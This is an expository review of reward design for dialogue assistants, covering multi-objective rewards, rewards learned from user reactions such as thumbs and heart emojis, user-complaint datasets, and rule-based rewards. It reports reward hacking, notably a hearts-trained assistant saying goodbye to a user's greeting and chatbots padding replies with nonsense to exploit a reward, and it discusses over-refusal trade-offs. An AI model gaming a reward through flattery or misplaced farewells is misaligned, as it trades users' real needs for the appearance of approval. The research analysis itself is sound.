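MINT generates eight replies to each turn, and a small Llama model scores each reply for progress and emotional quality. MINT then trains the dialogue model to prefer the reply whose lower score is highest over the one whose lower score is lowest. On 406 turns from held-out emotional-support conversations, the lower score averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained by imitation, and both individual scores also rose. In price negotiations, the average lower score rose from 0.58 for the starting model to 0.66. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from using the lower score and how much came from simply training on the Llama model's scores. The same Llama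 model also scored the replies in the evaluation.

The minimum rule has no explicit weights, but it treats a score of 0.6 for warmth as equal to 0.6 for help. If the judge scores help more strictly, training will concentrate on help. Changing the scoring instructions for one objective can therefore have the same effect as changing a weight.

### Choosing a point on the front

A curve of success against turns shows how many extra turns each additional percentage point of success requires, but not whether the gain justifies a longer dialogue. Ultes and colleagues chose a weight near the plateau, which assumes that users will accept extra turns as long as success keeps rising noticeably. If the policy takes weights as input, this decision can wait until someone sets them for a particular user.

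Designers can use users' ratings to estimate how many turns a success is worth, though the estimate may hold only for one service. In Rieser and Lemon's equation for drivers, a success was worth just under six turns, which would make policy A the best choice. To match the preferences of Walker's e-mail callers, the bonus for success had to be above about 64, which would make B or C the best choice. Yang and colleagues propose inferring the weights from overall scores on a new task. Their method identified the most important objective in simple navigation tasks after 15 attempts, but they did not try it on dialogue.

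Developers with enough users can also compare several weightings in live tests, as Meta did in an experiment described in the next section. Callers could rate policies A, B, C and D directly, without anyone estimating a weight, and might prefer D. Someone must still decide whose judgement counts. In ByteDance's sales calls, for example, a higher conversion rate means that more people accept a loan, which the company and the borrower may value differently.

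## Rewards learned from user reactions to deployed assistants

Researchers testing a telephone system could ask each of a few hundred callers for a rating. A chat assistant may have millions of users, most of whom never rate anything. If one reply in a thousand gets a reaction, a service that sends ten million replies a day still collects 10,000 reactions, far more than any of the telephone studies had. But the other replies go unrated, and the users who react are not a random sample. Developers therefore use the reactions to train a reward model, which can score every reply.

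### Two early deployments

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes MILABOT, a chatbot that talked about films, politics and pets with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices. Twenty-two components proposed replies, and a policy picked one. At the end of a conversation, the system asked users for an optional score from 1 to 5.

The longer report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), explains how the team fitted a reward to these scores. A linear regression predicted the score from 23 features, such as the length of the reply, the number of turns so far and whether the user's last message sounded confused. On 1,085 held-out dialogues, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores. Its mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always predicting the average. The team had only 4,340 rated dialogues,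 and a single misunderstanding near the end could ruin the score of a good conversation. They also left out users who gave no score, many of whom were probably disappointed, so they expected a significant bias.

As an alternative, the team had crowdworkers rate almost 200,000 candidate replies for appropriateness. It then randomly assigned Alexa users to six policies and collected about 200 scores for each.

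| Basis for choosing replies | Average user score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 2.80 |
| Crowdworkers' ratings, adjusted with the learned reward | 2.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on users' scores | 2.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | 2.84 |
| Reinforcement learning on crowdworkers' ratings, in a simulation | 3.15 |

The two policies that used the reward fitted to users' scores did no better than the hand-written rule. The best policy took its reward from a model of the crowdworkers' ratings. Serban and colleagues report its lead over the rule as significant, but the lead was only about 1.9 standard errors. In a second test with about 600 scores per policy, this policy averaged 2.92, while the policy trained directly on users' scores averaged 3.06. The two performed almost equally well in a third test.

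Meta collected far more reactions with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,000 of its conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Thirty-one per cent of users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, but only about 4.5 per cent of the bot's messages received either.

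Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages. They considered 90 per cent of the liked messages good, but also 82 per cent of those without a reaction, so a thumbs-up was weak evidence of quality. A thumbs-down was more informative, though the crowdworkers approved of 53 per cent of the messages users had marked as nonsensical. The users may sometimes have been right about these, since they knew what they had meant to ask.

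A reward model trained on the 94,428 thumbs classified 80.7 per cent of test messages correctly, compared with 88.8 per cent for one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels. However, the test used only messages on which three crowdworkers agreed, which favours the model trained on crowdworkers' opinions. Removing users whose thumbs often contradicted a model's predictions raised the first model's accuracy to 82.0 per cent. This filter is meant to catch careless and malicious users, but it can also remove people with unusual tastes.

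Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were much more useful when they were first used to train a reward model. In experiments with a smaller version of the bot, an automatic judge rated 83.3 per cent of the starting model's replies as good. Training directly on the ratings raised this to 85.1 per cent. Training a reward model on the ratings, then using it to label all the bot's messages, raised it to 89.5 per cent. The reward model supplied many more labels and probably reduced the effect of some careless clicks. The final system, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Its reward model had also learned from crowdworkers and safety data, so the improvement can't be attributed to users' reactions alone.

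### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta later trained a version of its assistant, Meta AI, partly on heart emojis. Users can add a heart by pressing and holding a reply, and about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction.

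For the last of these, they used retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. In a logistic regression that adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a user hearted went with 8 per cent higher odds of retention. The same increase went with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. If 20 per cent of users normally stay, the odds are 0.25, and an 8 per cent increase raises them to 0.27, or a retention rate of 21.3 per cent.

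The correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes users stay. A cheerful person, or one who wants company, may give more hearts and return more often whatever the assistant writes. The figures of 8 and 5 per cent also do not show that hearts predict retention better than thumbs, because a 10-point difference may be much rarer for one signal than for the other. Returning is also an imperfect sign of benefit, since a user may come back because the first answer was wrong.

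Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect would be tiny at the scale of Meta's experiment. The most successful version raised the heart rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. If the figure of 8 per cent for every 10 points holds for so small a change, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02 per cent. The paper reports no retention results from the live test.

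### Predicting a heart

The reward model is a small Llama language model that reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the next reply will receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, of which 10 per cent had hearts. At the natural rate of 0.1 per cent, a million examples would have contained about 1,000 hearts. Oversampling hearted replies inflates the estimates but does not change how the model ranks replies. If the researchers sampled hearted and other replies at random, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.9 per cent.

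Reward models for assistants usually learn from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, but a heart applies to a single reply. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public collection of comparisons and kept one reply at random from each pair, labelled good or bad. A model trained on these single replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on full pairs. But random selection gave the good and bad replies similar prompts, whereas hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the assistant. A model can therefore predict many hearts from the topic without learning which reply is better.

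On new data, a reply with a heart scored higher than one without in about 85 per cent of random pairs. The score also tracked differences between whole versions of the assistant, which is more useful to a developer. The researchers averaged the scores of each of ten versions on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared each average with the change in the rate of hearts in earlier live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the result does not show how well the score works when a policy is trained to maximise it.

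### The live test

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model. The tasks were helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, safety, with a weight of 0.3, and hearts, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. A reply to a prompt from the hearts task received no helpfulness score, whereas ordinary scalarisation adds up several scores for the same reply.

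| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, that means about 1,000 hearts for the first version, 1,100 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.7 to 18.7 per cent for the 9.7 per cent gain, and 19 to 37 per cent for the 28 per cent gain. These calculations treat all prompts as independent, but one user can send many, so the true margins are probably wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The larger gain is much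 less likely to be due to chance.

The reward model predicted the direction of both changes but overestimated their size. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent, while real hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent.

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, whose scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the larger loss to about 2 per cent without changing any reply. The differences between scores are more meaningful. Under the formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.07 points means about 52 per cent. The researchers considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance.

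Users tended not to give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model gave refusals low scores. Filtering its training data hardly helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias, but safety violations still rose slightly.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while the length of replies hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The reward model distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate answers, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The increase in hearts is therefore good evidence that some users liked the new tone, but it does little to show that they received better information.

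### Learning to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often give a heart as a closing gesture, so they may put it on the farewell even if they are responding to earlier helpful replies. The reward model then learns to associate hearts with farewells.

Training reinforced that association. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, and Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. However, the version with the lower weight used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and in one example it replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and that the user should have a wonderful day.

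The reward applied to single replies, so it did not penalise the policy for ending a conversation too early. If training had maximised the sum of predicted hearts over a whole conversation, the policy would have lost the chance of later hearts by saying goodbye too early. However, maximising the sum could also have rewarded the policy for prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

Farewells probably account for little of the 28 per cent gain. Their share of replies rose by about 2 percentage points, and if they still received hearts at twice the average rate, this would raise the overall rate by only about 2 per cent. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. These are harder to judge than a misplaced "bye", because warmth may be what a user wants or may make replies less candid, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

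Lowering the weight on hearts reduced the problem. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high might work better, though they did not test this. A farewell could then earn points when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. The GDPO experiments used a similar condition, rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

### WildReward and the user's next message

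Many users who never click an emoji will tell an assistant that it has made a mistake. MILABOT's designers had already used such messages in a simple way, giving a reply no reward if the user's next message sounded negative. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a full reward model on them in *WILDREWARD*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. The users in WildChat had agreed to share their logs in return for free access.

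In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, then sorted messages from the whole collection into five levels.

| Level | Example from the labelling instructions | Value in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "This code doesn't run." | 2 |
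| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers then counted neutral messages as positive if they were close in time and topic to a positive one, which added about 12,300 examples. They also looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels. The final dataset had 186,000 examples.

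The reward model learns three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether its level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For a reply at level 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no. The reward is

$$R(x)=1+P(y>1\mid x)+P(y>2\mid x)+P(y>3\mid x)$$

where x is the conversation together with the reply. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Training uses only the order of the levels and doesn't assume that they are equally far apart. The final formula does, however, because it values a step from rejection to correction as much as one from engagement to satisfaction.

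The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3 per cent of the data but had a large effect. In a safety test of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the reward model correctly preferred refusals of harmful requests in 90.4 per cent of cases with the corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. But the corrections also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the right choice was to answer, from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. Peng and colleagues do not discuss this drop. A small change in how developers interpret complaints about refusals can therefore make a policy much more cautious.

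The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of eight conventional reward models on each benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct choices, but on the factual test the model picks the best of several replies.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, general | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench Hard, misleading style | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
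| PPE, factual correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward was strongest at telling a correct reply from a polished but wrong one, whereas Meta's model of heart reactions was weak at judging accuracy. This may be because people give hearts for warmth and write a follow-up when the code fails.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote eight replies and learned to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, chose the replies. The largest gain was on Alpaca Eval 2.0, from 33.1 to 41.3. WildReward's better results may be partly due to its being built on a newer language model than ArmoRM. A language model judged the replies on Alpaca Eval 2.0, and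 no users tried the trained assistant.

### How much of the reward comes from users

Another difficulty is that, under the labelling instructions, gpt-oss-120b may judge the assistant's reply itself when the user's message is unclear. It can mark a reply it considers good as positive engagement and one it considers poor as explicit rejection. The label then reflects the model's opinion rather than the user's.

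The paper doesn't give the number of these labels, but its other figures suggest there were many. In the first sample, only about 6 per cent of the messages that expressed an opinion were positive. In the final dataset, the proportion is almost 30 per cent, and the 12,300 added examples explain only a small part of the increase. A broader definition is unlikely to explain the rest, because the instructions for the first sample already counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive.

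*Learning through Discernment* (2026) handles unclear reactions more strictly. A language model first decides whether a message is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. The model scores the attempt only if the verdict is clear, giving 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 if one part missed what the user asked for and 0 for wrong. This discards more data, but every remaining score is based on something the user expressed.

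### Learning from the content of a complaint

Converting a complaint into a reward of 1 or 2 discards any explanation the user gave of what to change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the explanation without training a reward model. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been one word.

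The method calculates how probable each word of the original reply would have been if the model had seen the objection beforehand, and compares this with its original probability:

$$\log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here x is the conversation, o the user's objection, yᵢ the word being scored and y_{<i} the words before it. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of adding "water" from 0.4 to 0.02. "YES" then receives 0.41 points and "water" receives −3.0. Training therefore keeps the answer and discourages the unnecessary words, whereas a single rating for the whole reply could not separate the two.

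The formula resembles the reward implied by expert demonstrations, with the model that has read the complaint in place of the expert. It works only if the complaint is reasonable and the model understands it. If a user insists that a correct answer is false, the model may give that answer a lower probability after reading the complaint, and training will then discourage it.

### Evidence that follow-up messages are noisy

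Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection in which people tried out different models. More than half of these messages contained feedback, compared with 18 per cent in the WildReward sample. The two studies defined feedback differently. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to treat doubtful cases as neutral.

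Feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Peng and colleagues found few errors when they checked 200 labels from the larger gpt-oss-120b, so the poor results may be partly due to the older model.

Praise was a problem even when the detector recognised it. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users congratulated a model for answering requests that it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around a model's safety rules. Rewarding praise would encourage the assistant to answer such requests.

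Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models in four ways. One method, KTO, made replies with positive feedback more likely and replies with negative feedback less likely. In the other three, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies for the models to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data. GPT-4 scored the answers on both benchmarks. WildBench has the longer and more complex questions.

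| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, positive and negative | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies, after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

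Training on the original replies improved Mistral, but it hardly changed Vicuna on MT-Bench and made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench. New replies to requests that had drawn complaints were more useful than new replies to random requests in only one of the four comparisons, which suggests that complaints were not a reliable guide to where a model most needed help. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required no feedback.

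Using the content of the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three imitation methods on WildBench. One reason may be that the new reply contains things the original request did not mention. Suppose a user asks for a plot and later complains that the y-axis has no label. Training on the original request and a labelled plot teaches the model to add the label without being asked. That helps this user, but another may have given detailed instructions and want nothing added.

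### Reconciling the results

WildReward and the 2025 study both used WildChat, yet one reports clear gains and the other mixed results. Part of the explanation may be that a reward model combines many reactions before it influences the policy. An unfair complaint about one good answer matters less when similar answers received fair reactions. The BlenderBot experiment supports this explanation, because the same thumbs ratings were much more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly.

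The age of the replies may also matter. Liu and colleagues' KTO training used replies from other, older models. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to score replies collected before training, the average benchmark result rose by 0.5 points, from 58.1 to 58.6. It rose by 4.5 points when the model wrote new replies throughout training. A reward model can score these new replies, while old complaints cover only earlier models' mistakes.

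Liu and colleagues also trained on random conversations, which let them separate the value of the feedback from that of a stronger model's answers. The WildReward experiment had no such control. Peng and colleagues found that, with equal amounts of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. But more users also bring more varied requests, which could help even if their reactions were uninformative. To measure what the reactions add, researchers could use gpt-oss-120b to label the same replies without access to the users' next messages. If a reward model trained on those labels did equally well, the language model's judgement alone could explain WildReward's results.

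## Written rules and rubrics compared with learned reward models

If a language model can judge replies well without seeing how users reacted, a developer can write criteria for a good reply and have the model apply them, instead of collecting reactions. Chatbot designers were already writing such criteria in 2016, when programs could check only simple signs of quality. Casual conversation has no task to complete, such as a booking, so the usual reward of task success minus number of turns does not apply, and the designer has to define a good reply directly.

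### Ease of answering, new information and coherence

Chatbots that imitated film subtitles had two well-known faults. They answered almost anything with "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other soon got stuck repeating a line. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to cure both by giving each reply the reward

$$r=0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$$

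The first term, r₁, measures ease of answering. The researchers listed eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea", and an ordinary chatbot estimates how probable each one is as an answer to the reply. The less probable they are, the higher r₁. The second term measures new information:

$$r_2=-\log\cos(h,h')$$

Here h and h′ are lists of numbers that represent the speaker's last two turns, and the cosine is close to 1 if the turns are alike. The third term measures coherence by adding two per-word log-probabilities, that of the reply given the last two turns and that of the preceding turn given the reply. The second penalises all-purpose replies such as "I don't know", which could follow many different questions.

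The novelty reward, r₂, is 0.11 for a new turn whose cosine similarity to the speaker's previous turn is 0.9, and 1.61 for one whose similarity is 0.2. After weighting, the less repetitive turn leads by 0.38 points, and it stays ahead unless its words are, on average, less than about half as probable in context as the other turn's. The researchers set this trade-off between novelty and coherence by hand.

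In training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns. Crowdworkers then compared the trained chatbot with one that optimised only a coherence measure much like r₃.

| Question to the crowdworkers | Three-part reward | Coherence only | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

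The reward made replies easier to answer and conversations better, but it hardly improved single replies. The conversations in the last row were between two copies of the same chatbot, so the judges read them without talking to the chatbot themselves. Simulated conversations also lasted longer before they broke down, 4.5 turns compared with 3.4. This is weaker evidence, because the test counted a conversation as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases, apparently the same eight that r₁ discourages.

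The chatbot's conversations also revealed a gap in the rules. Two copies could endlessly alternate between asking each other's name and age, because r₂ compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues acknowledged that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and would have preferred rewards from people.

Dropping a term from a reward can do more harm than weighting it badly. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a chatbot that teaches its user about a topic. The paper reports that rewarding the chatbot only for covering the material made it so incoherent that it did worse than the baseline, while rewarding it only for coherence made it uninformative. Only the two rewards together gave a clear improvement.

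### Signs of enjoyment in the user's words

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded a chatbot when users wrote positive messages, laughed (measured by counting each "ha") or kept the conversation going longer. They also rewarded it for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message. The signals came from real people, but the researchers chose which ones to reward. The chatbot learned only from 14,232 recorded exchanges with more than 40 earlier models.

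A chatbot trained without a KL penalty exploited the easiest rule by asking a question in every turn and filling each turn to the maximum length, mostly with nonsense. The penalty kept the language plausible, and the chatbot became polite and cheerful instead.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,179 exchanges. In both studies, paid users chatted with the models and rated five qualities, such as fluency and empathy, from 1 to 7. The table gives the total rating (from 5 to 35) for models with a KL penalty and a single reward. "Votes" means users could click to approve or disapprove of a reply.

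| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Long conversations | 13.57 | not tested |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Closeness in meaning to the user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Little repetition | not tested | 15.48 |
| No reinforcement learning | not reported | 16.03 |

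The researchers concluded from the first study that sentiment is a better source of reward than votes because users rarely vote. The second study does not support this conclusion. Votes did slightly better than sentiment, but the margins of error were about two points, so most of the order in the right-hand column could be due to chance.

The last row is more troubling. In 2020, no reward produced a chatbot that users rated above the one without reinforcement learning, and the 2019 study had also found no gain in quality ratings. The rewards did work in a narrow sense, since in the main 2020 comparison the two versions with a KL penalty drew more positive reactions than the starting model. But their total ratings were 12.18 and 11.30, compared with 16.03 for the starting model. The largest gap was in diversity. The researchers suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow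 range of lines that had earned high rewards.

Before training in 2020, Jaques and colleagues checked which possible reward signals were more common in replies that users had voted for. They dropped conversation length because it failed this check. The check is easy to run, but passing it didn't guarantee a good reward. Laughter passed, but rewarding it produced a chatbot with lower ratings than the starting model.

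### Composite rewards for answering questions

Factual questions have reference answers, so a rule can compare the reply with something definite. Lupart, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2025), in *ChatR1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions that depend on earlier turns. Suppose a user has been asking about European countries and now asks "Which one has the most wind?" The model works out what the user means, sends up to two queries to a search engine and writes an answer. Its reward is

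$$R=F_1(y,y^*)+0.2\,\max_k F_1(q_k,q^*)$$

where y is the answer, y* the reference answer and q_k the k-th query. The text q* restates the question so that it makes sense on its own, and either a person or GPT-4.1 writes it. F₁ is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If q* is "Which European country produces the most wind energy" and the model searches for "European country most wind energy", the texts share five words out of 5 + 8. F₁ is therefore 10/13, or 0.77, and the query earns 0.15 points even if the search finds nothing useful.

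This second term gives the learner some guidance when its answers are still wrong. It raised the smaller model's average F₁ on five datasets from 24.9 to 27.2 per cent, although the score on one dataset fell slightly. The benefit depended on good rewritten questions. On the TopiOCQA dataset, the model scored 24.4 without the query term, 24.7 with questions rewritten by T5, an older language model, and 29.4 with those from GPT-4.1. The formula is hand-designed, but it needs a reference answer and a rewritten question for every training example.

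Counting shared words is also a crude way to check whether an answer is correct. If the reference answer is "Germany produces the most wind energy", the reply "Germany" has an F₁ score of only 0.29, while "France produces the most wind energy" scores 0.83. F₁ was also the main evaluation measure, which favours a model that has learned how reference answers are worded. Lupart and colleagues found that many untrained models had a low F₁ but did reasonably well when a language model judged their answers. However, the two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.83, and BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning more than by exact wording, rose on all five datasets when the researchers added the query term.

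### Keywords in the user's next message

Everyday conversations with an assistant have no reference answers, but users often complain. WildReward used a large language model to interpret users' messages. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used a list of keywords instead. Words like "incorrect" or "redo" in the user's next message give a reward of −1, and words like "thanks" or "continue" give a reward of up to +1. The rule shrinks the reward if the message changes the subject, because the user's opinion of the last reply is then less clear.

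The rule takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can read the list. But it also makes silly mistakes. For example, it would deduct a point from the assistant when a programmer asks how to add a redo button to an app.

Hao and colleagues limited the damage by leaving the language model alone. The reward adjusts only a list of numbers for each user, which helps decide which of the user's stored preferences, such as "use Python", go into the prompt. The size of the adjustment is proportional to

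$$g\,(\hat r-b)$$

where r̂ is the reward, b is this user's average reward so far and g is a hand-set estimate of how far the choice of preferences was responsible. Suppose b is 0.2 and the user writes "redo this in Python". If the system had found no related preference, g is 0.9 and the result is −1.08. If it had found a closely related one, the language model probably ignored it, so g is 0.2 and the result is only −0.24.

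The test used 60 simulated users, each with 60 sessions of maths or programming. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the assistant, and a 70-billion-parameter one played the users.

| System | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Stored preferences, keyword reward | 55.2% | 26.4% |
| Stored preferences, no learning from rewards | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% |

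Learning from the keywords clearly helped the system choose preferences. Its advantage over learning from the written summaries was not significant for tasks solved and barely significant for sessions that ran out of turns. Hao and colleagues warn that simulated users may be too formulaic in insisting on their preferences, and a keyword list is best at catching formulaic complaints. They also built a language-model judge to replace the list, but have not tested whether the system learns better from it.

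### From a rubric to a number

A rubric replaces the keywords with yes-or-no questions about the reply, which a language model judge answers. Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The assistant replies: "I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. We can refund you. Please send us a photo of the damage." A developer has written four questions and given each a weight. For each question, the judge estimates the probability that the answer is yes.

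| Criterion | Weight | Probability of "yes" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether a refund is possible | 4 | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| Says what the customer has to do | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Says how long the refund will take | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Apologises without blaming the customer | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | 10 | | 7.77 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a reward of 0.78. The table also shows the developer what the reply is missing. If the assistant adds "You will have the money within five days" and the third probability rises to 0.97, the reward becomes 0.96. The reward would rise by the same amount even if refunds took three weeks, because the criterion covers only whether the reply gives a time. The developer could fix this by showing the judge the company's refund policy and adding a criterion about accuracy.

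### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, provides the most informative comparison with human ratings. OpenAI wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Human ratings had been poorly suited to teaching this. In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

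The method starts from a policy that says which requests to refuse and how. The researchers broke it down into yes-or-no statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Some features combine several statements: the probability of an ideal refusal, for instance, is the product of the probabilities that the reply refuses, does not lecture the user, and so on. The total reward is

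$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{model}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R_model is the score of a reward model that learned from human judgements of helpfulness, and the φᵢ are the grader's probabilities. The rules therefore supplement a learned reward model, which still judges everything the rules do not mention.

A designer could set the weights wᵢ by hand, but Mu and colleagues fitted them. For each of 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of different quality, such as a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one with the forbidden content. The written rules determine which reply is better, and the fitting procedure minimises the average of

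$$\max\left(0,\;1+R_{\text{worse}}-R_{\text{better}}\right)$$

If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Fitting the roughly 20 weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The researchers trained three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. The first used only the helpfulness data. The second added safety ratings from experienced annotators, who scored four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third added the rules. Members of the research team then judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. F1 combines the first two columns into one score.

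| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rules scored 5.4 F1 points higher than the one trained with human ratings, far more than the standard errors of about one point. It scored 1.3 points higher than the model trained on helpfulness data alone, a difference that could be chance. In a larger test with 790 dangerous prompts from real users, the rules made a clear difference. Llama Guard, an independent classifier, found unsafe content in 14.3 per cent of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 4.8 per cent with the rules and 1.2 per cent with human ratings.

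Human ratings produced the safest model, but the rules scored higher on F1 because it counts an unnecessary refusal as heavily as an unsafe reply. A developer who considers an unsafe reply five times as bad might prefer the model trained on human ratings. The evaluators were experts on the policy that the rules spell out, so they could judge whether a reply followed it, but their judgments don't show whether users would like the reply.

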